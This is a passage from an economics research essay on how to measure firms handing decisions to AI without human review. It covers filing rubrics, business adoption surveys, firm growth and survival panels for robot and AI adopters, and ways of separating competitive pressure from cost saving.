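Scores under Yu and colleagues' rubric rise with the importance of AI to a company's strategy and finances, rather than with how many decisions AI makes. The motor insurer from the first section would probably score 3 in all three years, or 4 once it mentioned savings, even though it delegated payments in the second year and dropped review in the third. Nvidia scored 5 every year from 2016, but it makes the chips that other companies run AI on, so it would score 5 even if its managers made every decision themselves. Fiserv scored 3, although software that blocks suspicious card payments may act without anyone checking first.

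Companies also have little reason to describe human review in filings. They must disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and removing adjusters from windshield claims may not be material. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, prefers this general principle to specific disclosure requirements for AI, according to the American Bar Association's article.

As with the review rate, a rubric for delegation should treat each kind of decision separately. For each kind, the coder would record who decides (a person, a person with an AI recommendation, or AI alone), who can stop or change a decision before it takes effect, what share of decisions people check before then, and what has changed since the previous year. The rubric must allow "not stated" as an answer to every question, so that coders don't treat silence as evidence of either review or automation. The coder should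 also copy out the words that support each answer to make disagreements easier to settle.

The table applies this rubric to the Fiserv passage that Yu and colleagues scored and to Presto's statements before and after its corrections.

| Question | Fiserv, 10-K for 2024 | Presto, October 2022 to May 2023 | Presto, October to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | Fraud mitigation, without details | Taking orders | Taking orders |
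| Who decides? | Not stated | AI | People at most restaurants, people or AI at test sites |
| Who can change it first? | Not stated | Not stated | Workers outside the restaurant |
| What share do people check first? | Not stated | None, by implication | People involved in all orders at most restaurants, over 70% at test sites |
| What changed? | Not stated | People removed, by implication | Not stated |

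The SEC's account of the newer version of Presto Voice is detailed enough to calculate the two measures from the previous section. People entered about 70 of every 100 orders, and AI completed about 30 without human support. The review rate for the AI's decisions was therefore close to zero, and about 30 percent of all orders took effect without a human check. At restaurants with the original version, AI made no ordering decisions, so there was no delegation and no review rate to calculate.

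The Fiserv column is probably more typical. If most filings produce rows of "not stated", researchers will know that filings can't measure review and can look elsewhere before building a large dataset. Interviews in the trade press may be more useful. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, a later chief executive said that human agents stepped in too often, which limited the AI's efficiency and its ability to learn. Presto was testing a version without human agents, called Pure AI, and warned restaurants that it would probably perform worse at first. The article describes a decision to remove human involvement and gives a reason unrelated to competitors.

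This rubric would give clear but wrong answers for Presto's early statements. Researchers should therefore check a sample of companies against evidence that is harder to tailor to investors, such as job advertisements for claims reviewers, contracts with outsourcing firms and, where a company will share them, logs showing who entered each decision.

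## Surveys and usage records on who adopts AI and why

Researchers can use surveys to ask managers who makes a decision, which company filings rarely show. Statistical agencies in the United States and Europe now regularly survey businesses about AI, but they mostly ask whether a business uses it at all and seldom ask whether anyone checks its output.

### The official series and a change of question

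The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses in six groups. Each group gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. From September 2023, businesses reported whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover the use of AI in any business function. An insurer that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the original question and yes to the broader one.

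Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, puts the share of firms using AI at 10 percent in September 2025, under the old wording of the Census survey question. Under the new wording, the share was 17.3 percent in early November and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that charts the Census data. The measured share rose by about 7.3 percentage points between September and November 2025, as much as it did over the following eleven months. Little of that first increase was real growth, since Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the old series rose by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September.

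Joining the two series would create a false burst of switching at the point where the question changed. Multiplying the old figures by a constant wouldn't correct this, because the effect of the change differed by industry. Allen found that it raised the reported rate by 47 percent in professional services but by 159 percent in manufacturing. The safest course is to fit a model to each period separately.

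The newer series was fairly flat at first, staying between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). More than half of the rise since November therefore came after early May. AI use is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the figures published on October 22, averaged over six surveys, which were 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49.

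In the European Union, 20 percent of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. National rates ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that Denmark also had the largest one-year increase, 14.5 percentage points, so its lead grew. The EU and US totals aren't directly comparable, because more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees and Eurostat excludes firms of that size.

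### Why other surveys give much higher figures

| Who the figure covers | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms | AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US firms | AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
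| US workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by employees, with executives answering | Any AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any AI | 2025 | 20% |

Allen thinks the largest source of disagreement is probably whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. But this difference in counting explains less than he suggests. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate rose only from 18 to 32 percent, far short of the 78 percent in the executive survey. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the weighted Census rate was 60 to 70 percent.

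Differences in question wording and in who responds probably explain much of the rest. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI, whereas a few years ago security worries may have made firms reluctant to admit it. If so, part of the measured growth comes from a change in people's willingness to report AI use. Another weakness is the Census survey's response rate, which was about 10 percent during the period Bonney and colleagues studied.

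Surveys by consultancies and banks require even more caution. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a comparison that put AI adoption at about 9 percent according to the Census and 72 percent according to the consultancy McKinsey. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs' finding that 86 percent of small businesses used AI in August 2026, but the bank surveyed only graduates of its own training program.

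An employment-weighted adoption rate suits the four-parameter model better than a count of firms because it is closer to a share of output. It still doesn't measure x, because a firm can use AI every day without letting it decide anything.

### Questions about tasks and checking

The Census Bureau came closest to measuring delegation in a survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. It asked firms whether AI helped workers with their tasks, took over tasks or created new ones. Among users, 66 percent said that AI only helped. Their answers imply that AI had taken over a task at no more than 34 percent of users, or roughly 6 to 8 percent of all firms, depending on whether "users" includes firms where only individual workers use it. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

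Survey answers about whether AI takes over tasks or helps workers do them don't show how often people review the AI's decisions. When an insurer's software sets a payment and an adjuster checks it, her manager could honestly say either that AI has taken over setting payments or that it helps the adjuster do her job. If the insurer later drops the check, the manager might not change the answer.

In a July 2024 McKinsey survey, 27 percent of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees checked all of its output before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. The survey predates the spread of coding agents, and each respondent was guessing for a whole organization. The question also covered every kind of output together, from contracts to meeting summaries.

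Nearly three quarters of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees use the technology. This doesn't show how closely they check their employees' work, since the owner of a five-person business may read everything her staff produce without having a written policy.

Most research on firms doesn't record human involvement either. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies and nine kinds of data, including official surveys, patents, job advertisements and company filings. He coded them on whether a use of AI is new to the market, whether the firm built or bought the system, what the firm wants from it, and what type of AI it is. He didn't code whether a person checks the output. He treats autonomy as a way of deploying a technology, and sets AI agents aside because they are recent and poorly documented.

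In one of Castellacci's hypothetical examples, an insurance broker assembles purchased language models into an automated service that sorts claims. He classifies this as a new use of purchased technology, aimed at customers. The classification would be the same whether an adjuster read every claim or none, so it omits how much human review remains.

His main proposal would still help. He argues that researchers should record each application of AI separately, because a single answer for a firm averages over applications that have little in common. The insurer's injury and windshield claims present the same problem. A researcher could add a fifth question to his four, asking what share of an application's outputs a person checks before they take effect. Public registers sometimes contain part of the answer. For example, the British tax authority's digital assistant handled 5.48 million interactions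 in 2024 and 2025 and passes complex cases to human advisers, but Castellacci's description doesn't include the number passed on.

### Reasons for adopting and for holding back

Eurostat asks firms that considered AI why they decided against it. In 2025, 70 percent cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent legal uncertainty and only 18 percent that AI wouldn't be useful, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, a page from the AI Council, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI). Euronews (2026) also lists data privacy among the main barriers. The Eurostat figures leave out firms that never considered AI, which may be the most likely to think it useless. The share citing legal uncertainty suggests that rules can slow adoption, though some managers may blame the law because they want it loosened.

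Less is known about why firms adopt AI. Only four of the 44 studies in Castellacci's review record what firms want from it. He sorts the possible objectives into efficiency, sales or service to outside users, and the search for new ideas. Pressure from rivals could motivate any of these. He suggests that firms buy standard customer-facing AI defensively, "to avoid falling behind", though he did not measure this. Such purchases would count as rival-driven switching if competitors had already bought the AI.

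Castellacci also classified 1,140 uses of AI in US federal agencies, which have no competitors in the ordinary sense, and 33 cases from a World Economic Forum collection drawn largely from companies. Efficiency was the aim of 72 percent of the federal uses and 54 percent of the Forum cases. So organizations without rivals often automate for efficiency, as the Australian welfare agency did. The difference between the two percentages is less informative, because the Forum chose cases that had worked well and Castellacci assigned the federal aims by each system's subject area, which meant that nearly all law enforcement and health uses counted as efficiency.

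The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that rural owners in the Goldman Sachs survey were less focused than others on using AI to compete with larger businesses, yet 80 percent of them used it, close to the 86 percent for the whole sample. This is weak evidence against rivalry as the main cause of adoption, because the group is self-selected and wanting to take customers from a bigger company isn't the same as fearing one that has already automated.

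Even a survey with better questions would have trouble separating competitive pressure from cost savings as reasons for delegating to AI, because both can produce the same answer. An insurer's manager who says she dropped human review to save money may need to save it only because a competitor has cut its premiums. Another manager may tell the staff that competition forced the change when the savings alone would have persuaded him. A test of cause requires knowing what each company would have done without rivals, which neither manager has seen.

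Stated aims also predict results poorly. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave in a 2019 Census survey, such as automating tasks or widening the range of products, with later data on each industry's output, inputs and productivity. They found some links, notably with spending on research and development. But according to a summary of their paper in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, they often found no clear connection between motives and later results. Managers may still have reported their motives accurately, since firms may have tried to save labor and failed, or a few may have succeeded without changing the figures for a whole industry.

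Businesses are better at predicting whether they will use AI. Highfill and Samuels found that expectations came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In these totals, however, a firm that adopts unexpectedly cancels out one that planned to adopt and didn't.

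Managers and employees also disagree about how AI will affect employment at their firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity so far, so most of them were describing plans rather than effects they had seen.

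### What recorded usage adds

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations, rather than self-reports. It tracks each customer week by week and links some of the accounts to the financial statements of US public companies.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the system produced for these customers grew sevenfold. Among organizations that had joined by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If the starting amount was 1, the total rose by 6 and existing customers contributed about 3. About half of the growth therefore came from organizations that would have answered "yes" to a yes-or-no survey question at both dates, so the survey would have missed it.

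Growth also sped up in early 2026 for every group of customers at once, regardless of when they had joined. Chatterji and colleagues infer that the cause affected customers broadly. One possible cause is an improvement in the product. A researcher could mistake the effects of such a change for firms copying one another, as with Anthropic's new default in Claude Code.

In the financial data, adopters differed from other companies to begin with. Their median revenue was $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for companies with no matching account. Companies in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt. Adoption was also more common among companies that already had higher revenue per employee. If adopters later grow faster than other companies, some of the difference may come from advantages they had before they bought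 AI. An estimate of σ that ignored those advantages could be too high.

The logs also have limits. A company without a ChatGPT Enterprise account counts as a non-adopter even if it uses a competing product. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. To protect commercial information, they used only a random sample of the public companies with accounts, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate from their counts.

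More importantly for delegation, nearly all the recorded text came from ordinary chat rather than agents, so somebody typed a request and presumably saw the answer. The most common uses were writing documents, technical work and drafting messages. The records don't show whether people corrected the drafts or sent them unread, so a sevenfold increase in text could occur without AI making any more decisions. Measuring the number of decisions AI makes would require joining OpenAI's data to customers' own records of what they did with each answer.

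The study helps explain why executives' answers may be unreliable. Executives, founders and partners sent fewer messages than other users at the same firm, while early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than average. Yotzov and colleagues similarly found that executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week. Executives who answer surveys for their company may therefore know less about how it uses AI than its early-career workers do.

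### Abandoned projects and restored jobs

The reversal rate, r, is the hardest parameter to estimate from surveys. The Census rate rose by 7.3 points between November 2025 and early October 2026. That could mean 7.3 percent of firms started using AI and none stopped, or 12.3 percent started and 5 percent stopped. Because each business receives the questionnaire four or five times in a year, the Census Bureau could count the firms that switch from yes to no. But the question covers only two weeks, so a small firm that happened not to use AI in one of those periods would look like a reversal. The sample also changes every year, so the Bureau would miss any firm that stops using AI after 18 months.

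A firm can also bring people back and keep its AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna would have answered "yes" to the Census question throughout. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice system and planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, but reversed the plan in 2025. Both companies have many competitors, so competition doesn't make reversal impossible, but two well-publicized cases can't show how often it happens.

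Figures on abandoned projects are easier to find. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, reported in 2025 that 42 percent of the companies it surveyed had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17 percent a year earlier. No decisions had yet been handed over to AI in these projects, so in the four-parameter model their failure doesn't add to r. It lowers m, the rate of independent switching, or b if the firm had been following a rival.

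*New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that 14 percent of small businesses are paid to fix AI-generated work and that 23 percent have gained customers who want a person to do the job. The repair work may be evidence of reversal, if clients had been using the AI's work unchecked and now pay someone to correct it. The gain in customers is evidence about σ, because some of them may have left automated firms. Demand is also moving toward AI, since businesses in the same survey that used AI frequently estimated that they lost 7 percent of revenue to customers who now used AI instead of hiring them.

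## Growth and survival of automating and non-automating firms

A competitive delegation model predicts that automating firms grow faster than others and go out of business less often, by enough to change which firms make up the market. A firm that gains market share from automated rivals because customers want a person to do the work should be the exception. The parameter σ measures the automating firms' advantage in percentage points of growth a year. Economists estimate such advantages from firm panels, datasets that follow the same companies over several years. The available panels don't record which firms have stopped reviewing AI decisions, so the nearest evidence comes from firms that bought industrial robots or hired AI specialists.

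In the replicator equation, if no firm switches, the ratio of automating firms' sales to other firms' sales grows at the rate σ. If automating firms start with 20 percent of the market, this ratio is one to four and must quadruple for them to reach half the market. That takes (ln 4)/σ years, which is about 14 years if σ is 10 percentage points per year, 35 years if it is 4, and 69 years if it is 2.

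### Robots in France and Spain

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) follows 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots in that period, but they employed 20 percent of manufacturing workers. The paper compares these buyers with other firms in the same narrow industry and local labor market, allowing for differences in initial size and productivity. The buyers' value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs) grew by about 20 percent more over the five years, or 4 percentage points a year. Weighting firms by employment reduces the gap to 9.4 percent, or slightly under 2 points a year. The weighted figure is the better guide to σ, because market shares depend mostly on what large firms do.

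Some of the buyers' growth came at their competitors' expense. For each firm, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the share of its markets held by competitors that bought robots. In the weighted estimates, a firm for which this share was 10 percentage points higher lost 2.5 percent of its employment and 2.1 percent of its value added, though the margin of error for value added includes zero. Combining the buyers' gains with their rivals' losses, the researchers estimate that robot adoption at the average level in their sample was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment.

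In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They compared firms that adopted robots with firms that didn't, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters beforehand, and found that robots raised adopters' output by 20 to 25 percent within four years. Their estimates also imply that if robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to one half, the other firms lose about 10 percent of their jobs and 11 to 13 percent of their output. But when they measured the spread of robots by the number installed in each industry, the estimated losses were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

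Of the 644 Spanish firms that started using robots, 397 kept using them continuously. The rest stopped, and some stopped and started several times. In the reweighted estimates, robots raised output by about 23 percent across all 644 firms and by about 33 percent among the 397. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the comparison suggests that a researcher who leaves out the firms that stopped will overestimate how much adoption raises output.

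These gains may also be temporary. In the replicator equation, automating firms outgrow the others by σ every year indefinitely, but a robot that cuts costs once may raise output only once. If adopters with 20 percent of a market expand by 25 percent and then grow at the same pace as everyone else, their share rises to about 24 percent and stops there. In Spain, robot users did better than other firms on productivity growth up to 2007, but firms without robots did markedly better from then until 2014.

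### AI specialists and company growth

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses résumés and job advertisements to count AI specialists at US public companies, and compares the change in each company's share of AI workers between 2010 and 2018 with its growth. If one company's share rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more than another's, its sales grew by 19.5 percent more over the eight years (about 2.2 points a year) and its employment by 18.1 percent more.

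The growth came mainly from new products. Companies that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but the researchers found no change in sales per worker or in patents on production processes. Replacing workers didn't appear to be the main reason for the growth. This differs from the example of the insurer and its adjusters, because an insurer that uses AI to design a new kind of policy can grow without delegating any claim decisions.

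The gains were much stronger in companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. But those industries also grew overall, at least among public companies, so the adopters' gains didn't come entirely from their rivals.

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found a link with productivity as well, using data from 2018 to 2024. According to a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank, when a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, its sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more over the six years. Its total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) grew by 7.5 points more. The paper attributes the gains to organization capital, the firm-specific knowledge that staff build up by doing the work. If that is right, early adopters could keep an advantage that later buyers of the same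 software can't quickly copy, and σ might last longer for AI than for robots.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found positive effects on labor productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services. These effects are the executives' own estimates, and those who have just paid for an AI system may overestimate its benefits.

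The table converts the growth results into rough yearly gaps. The last row compares companies that differ in how much AI talent they hired, so it doesn't estimate σ in the same sense as the other rows.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in growth | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, each firm counted equally | Robot buyers and other firms, 2010–2015 | 20% in value added | 4.1 |
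| Acemoglu and colleagues, weighted by employment | Robot buyers and other firms, 2010–2015 | 9.4% in value added | 1.9 |
| Koch and colleagues | Robot users and similar non-users, within four years | 20–25% in output | 4.6–5.6 |
| Babina and colleagues | Companies one standard deviation apart in AI hiring, 2010–2018 | 19.5% in sales | 2.2 |

### Lower profits before higher ones

An insurer that automates has to pay for software and reorganize its work before it saves anything. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. Yu and colleagues looked for a J-curve by comparing the AI scores they gave S&P 500 companies with the companies' accounts. Outside the technology sector, a company's net profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 (AI built into particular products or processes) than at a score of 1. At a score of 5 (AI at the core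 of the business), the margin was 12.6 points higher.

The evidence for both parts of the curve is thin. When the researchers compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gain at the top of the scale grew to 15 points, but only 19 companies outside the technology sector have a score of 5, so a couple of companies can greatly affect the result. In the same data, a score of 5 was associated with a 23 percent lower market valuation relative to assets. Yu and colleagues traced much of this difference to Align Technology, which makes dental products, and Paycom, a payroll software company. Without those two companies, the valuation was 13 percent lower.

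Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI scores and revenue per employee. They suggest that the productivity gains may not have arrived yet, or that companies with less productive staff find AI more attractive. They warn repeatedly that their results are correlations and do not establish causation.

Higher profits alone wouldn't show that competition selects for firms that automate. An insurer that drops its adjusters earns more on each policy if it keeps its premiums the same, but it gains market share only if it lowers premiums or if customers value faster payment of claims.

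The dip matters more for competitive delegation models. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found a similar pattern in US Census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first, partly because unfinished goods piled up, and early adopters later grew faster on average if they survived the losses. σ could therefore be negative for the first few years. A cautious insurer might gain customers while its rivals struggle with their new systems, and an insurer with thin margins might not survive trying to automate. Competition could then slow delegation, because firms that can't afford a bad year will put it off.

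### Better firms adopt first

Strong firms are more likely to adopt new technology. In France, 13 percent of the firms in the top 1 percent of their industry by sales bought robots, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth. Spanish firms that adopted robots already had higher output and labor productivity beforehand. Some advantages, such as a firm's own records, are harder to see in accounts. Castellacci describes how the consulting firm KPMG applied a purchased AI assistant to 200,000 pages of records from its past software migrations, and reportedly halved its coding errors. Competitors that buy the same assistant don't have those records.

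Event studies deal with part of this problem by comparing the growth of automating firms with that of firms that hadn't automated, in each year before and after automation. Suppose automating insurers grew by 6 percent a year before they automated and 8 percent a year afterwards, while other insurers grew by 3 percent and then 2 percent. The gap was 3 points before automation and 6 points afterwards, so automation can explain only 3 points of the later gap.

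Babina and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that companies that invested in AI were not growing unusually fast beforehand, and that their growth picked up two to three years later. The Spanish evidence is less clear. In one appendix estimate covering all 644 firms, output was already about 9 percent higher four years before the firms used robots, which suggests that growth led firms to buy robots as well as robots leading firms to grow. Among the 397 continuous users, the early gap was only 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

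When firms adopt at different dates, simple event studies may compare a firm that has just automated with one that automated years ago and is still benefiting, which makes the recent adopter's gain look too small. Morse and Nain (2026) used one of the newer methods that avoid such comparisons and found that output, profits and employment grew faster at firms whose innovations drew on AI. As in the study of AI specialists, they concluded that automation wasn't the main reason.

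No event study can rule out the effect of a simultaneous change, such as a new chief executive who buys AI and also opens 50 branches. Babina and colleagues therefore looked for differences in AI investment that were largely unrelated to a company's prospects. Companies that had long hired from universities with strong AI research found it easier to recruit AI graduates after 2010. The extra AI investment from these ties also predicted faster growth. For this to show causation, the ties must have helped companies only through AI. The researchers found that the ties didn't predict growth before 2010, and that general strength in computer science didn't explain the result.

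How much of this correction to apply to σ depends on what σ is used for. To forecast the automated share of a market, a researcher can use the whole 6-point gap between the insurers, because market share depends on actual sales, whatever caused them. A cautious insurer deciding whether to drop review should count only the 3 points that automation might have caused, because copying a well-managed rival's software would not improve its own management.

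### Firms that disappear from the data

The French panel includes only firms that were active throughout 2010 to 2015, so firms that bought robots and then failed are missing. Suppose 100 automating insurers each have $1 million in sales. Ten go bankrupt after their software makes expensive mistakes, and the other 90 grow by 10 percent. Another 100 insurers of the same size keep their adjusters, and all survive and grow by 2 percent. In a panel of survivors, the automating insurers grow 8 points faster. But when the bankrupt firms are included, the automating insurers' total sales fall from $100 million to $99 million while the others' rise to $102 million, so the true σ for that year is minus 3 points.

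The S&P 500 data may have a similar gap. The index replaces roughly 20 companies a year, so a complete record of its members over ten years would include nearly 700 companies, but Yu and colleagues studied 510. Their sample probably consists mostly of recent members traced back to 2016, so it would leave out companies that dropped out of the index after an AI project went badly.

Exit-hazard models use the firms that fail instead of discarding them. The hazard is the chance that a firm still in business at the start of a year closes during it. A common form is

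h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βA + γZ)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at time t, A is 1 for an automating firm and 0 for any other, and Z stands for traits such as size and debt. If 5 percent of non-automating firms close each year and exp(β) is 0.6, about 3 percent of otherwise similar automating firms do. The lower failure rate adds up to 2 points a year to σ. If the firms that close are only a quarter of the average size, it adds about half a point.

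A firm has to survive long enough to automate, which creates another source of bias. If an insurer opens in 2015 and automates in 2025, researchers should set A to 0 until 2025 and to 1 afterwards. Otherwise they would count ten years of survival before automation as evidence that automating is safe. They should also separate bankruptcies from takeovers, since a rival may buy an insurer because its software works well. If healthier firms automate first, a hazard model corrects for this only through the traits researchers include in Z.

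Evidence on firm exit is scarce, even for robots. The Spanish survey distinguishes firms that closed from those that stopped answering. The introduction to *Robots and Firms* refers to significantly higher exit rates among non-adopters as robots spread, but the results section calls the evidence weak. For AI, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that invested more in AI had steadier sales, earnings and cash flows. Steadier cash flow should make bankruptcy less likely, but this is an inference rather than a measured exit rate.

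### AI investment and human review

The panels differ in what they count as adoption. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that different measures of companies' AI efforts capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. None of the panels measures human review, which limits their use for testing competitive delegation. A welding robot, for example, replaces labor without taking over a decision about a customer, and an insurer that doubles its AI staff may be building better software for adjusters who still check every payment.

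The estimates in the table therefore don't show what an insurer gains by dropping review. The gain could be smaller than the estimates if most of the benefit comes from having the software and the adjuster adds little delay, or larger if customers care mainly about speed. To measure it, a researcher would compare sales and closures over several years among insurers that have similar software but different review rates.

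### Selection and switching among 100 firms

Even a fairly large σ can contribute little to the spread of automation. Suppose a market has 100 firms of equal size, 20 of which automate. Over a year, the automating firms grow by 10 percent and the others by 2 percent, and 8 of the others switch. The automated share rises from 20 to 29.1 percent. If no firm had switched, it would have risen to 21.2 percent, so selection accounts for 1.2 points and switching for 7.9.

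In this example σ is 8 points, higher than any estimate in the table. Selection still contributes much less than switching because it is slow while the automated share is small. In the four-parameter model, selection contributes more than switching only if σx exceeds m + bx, the fraction of the remaining market that switches each year. When x is 20 percent and σ is 2 points, that fraction would have to be below 0.4 percent.

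The French figures allow a rough comparison of switching and selection in real firms. If none of the 598 robot buyers had robots before 2010, their purchases moved firms with 20 percent of manufacturing employment into the robot-using group within five years. If their share of employment approximates their share of output, growing by an extra 9.4 percent would have raised that share only to about 21.5 percent. Some of the buyers surely had robots already, which would reduce the contribution of switching. But even if half of them did, switching would still be several times as important as selection.

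The effect of new firms should be counted separately. If four firms of the original size enter the 100-firm market and automate their decisions from the start, the automated share reaches 31.7 percent. Entry contributes about 2.6 percentage points of this, twice as much as selection. The four-parameter model leaves out entry, so a researcher who fits it to a market with many start-ups would wrongly attribute their effect to one of its parameters.

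### What this implies for σ

Economists who study market selection have long divided changes in an industry's productivity into changes inside firms, shifts of market share between firms, and entry and exit. They often find that the faster growth of productive firms explains little of the total change. The French study linked 3.29 percentage points of the fall in manufacturing labor's share of income to differences between firms. The expansion of robot adopters similarly accounted for only 0.14 of those points. Most came from adopters that were already large and cut their own labor share.

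Exceptions tend to involve entry and exit. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all labor productivity growth in US retail in the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. The same could happen in insurance if start-ups without adjusters took over the market, but this would not show up in a panel of established insurers.

A σ of about 2 points a year is a reasonable starting value for a competitive delegation model, with a range from slightly below zero to about 5. Versions in which the advantage fades after four or five years are also worth testing. These σ values are closer to the 1 percent a year in the first section's example than to the 10 percent, which partly answers Davidson's question about how strong the pressure is. At 2 points, selection alone would take decades to replace cautious firms.

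Managers may feel strong pressure to automate even when σ is low. An insurer that expects to lose customers may drop review before it loses any, which counts as switching. The insurers that keep their adjusters are probably those that lose least by doing so, perhaps because their customers are loyal or their claims are complicated. Comparing their growth with that of automating insurers would therefore understate what a typical insurer would lose by not automating.

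## Separating competitive pressure from independent cost saving

If automation spreads mainly because firms change their own practice, we next need to know why they change it. In the four-parameter model, b covers firms that switch because their rivals have, and m covers firms that would have switched anyway. Competitors tend to automate at about the same time, but this is weak evidence for b because they also buy from the same vendors at the same prices, hire from the same pool of staff and read the same news. Economists have better ways to separate b from m, and have applied some of them to AI in the past few years. Nearly all of this work is about whether firms adopt AI, rather than whether they stop reviewing its decisions.

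### The reflection problem

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) calls this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), a lecture, gives two explanations for why members of a group behave alike. Each may be responding to what the others do, or they may be similar people in similar circumstances.

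Suppose two motor insurers, A and B, share a market. The percentage of claims that each pays without human review depends on its own reasons to automate, s, plus a fraction β of the other's percentage:

A = s_A + βB and B = s_B + βA

If the two insurers have the same s, both end up at s/(1 − β). If both are at 60 percent, s could be 60 with no rivalry, or 30 with a β of 0.5. If the software improves and both move to 80 percent, s has risen to 80 under the first explanation or to 40 under the second, so more years of the same data won't show which is right.

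An event that directly affects only one of the two firms would help. Suppose B's foreign parent company gives it better software, which adds 15 points to s_B. If β is 0.5, B rises from 60 to 80 percent and A rises from 60 to 70. If β is zero, B rises to 75 and A stays at 60. In both cases, dividing A's change by B's change gives β. Economists call such an event an instrument, and most of the designs below are attempts to find one.

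Manski also showed that researchers can't infer anything about group influence unless they already know who belongs to which group. To study insurers, they need to know which insurers compete with each other. If a researcher treats every insurer in the country as a rival of every other, all insurers face nearly the same average, and the researcher can't distinguish the effect of that average from a national trend.

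Much of the evidence that AI spreads between firms doesn't separate competitive pressure from other reasons for adopting it. Castellacci's review includes a 2024 study of over 1.1 million websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which found that AI spread like an epidemic among firms that were close together or connected through networks. Neighboring firms may be rivals, but they also share suppliers, local universities and employees who move from one to another.

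### The regression a researcher would want

With records on many insurers in many markets, a researcher could estimate b directly. The sample would contain only insurers that still review claims of a given kind, and the regression would be

yᵢₜ = bRᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γSᵢₜ + μₖ + τₜ + eᵢₜ

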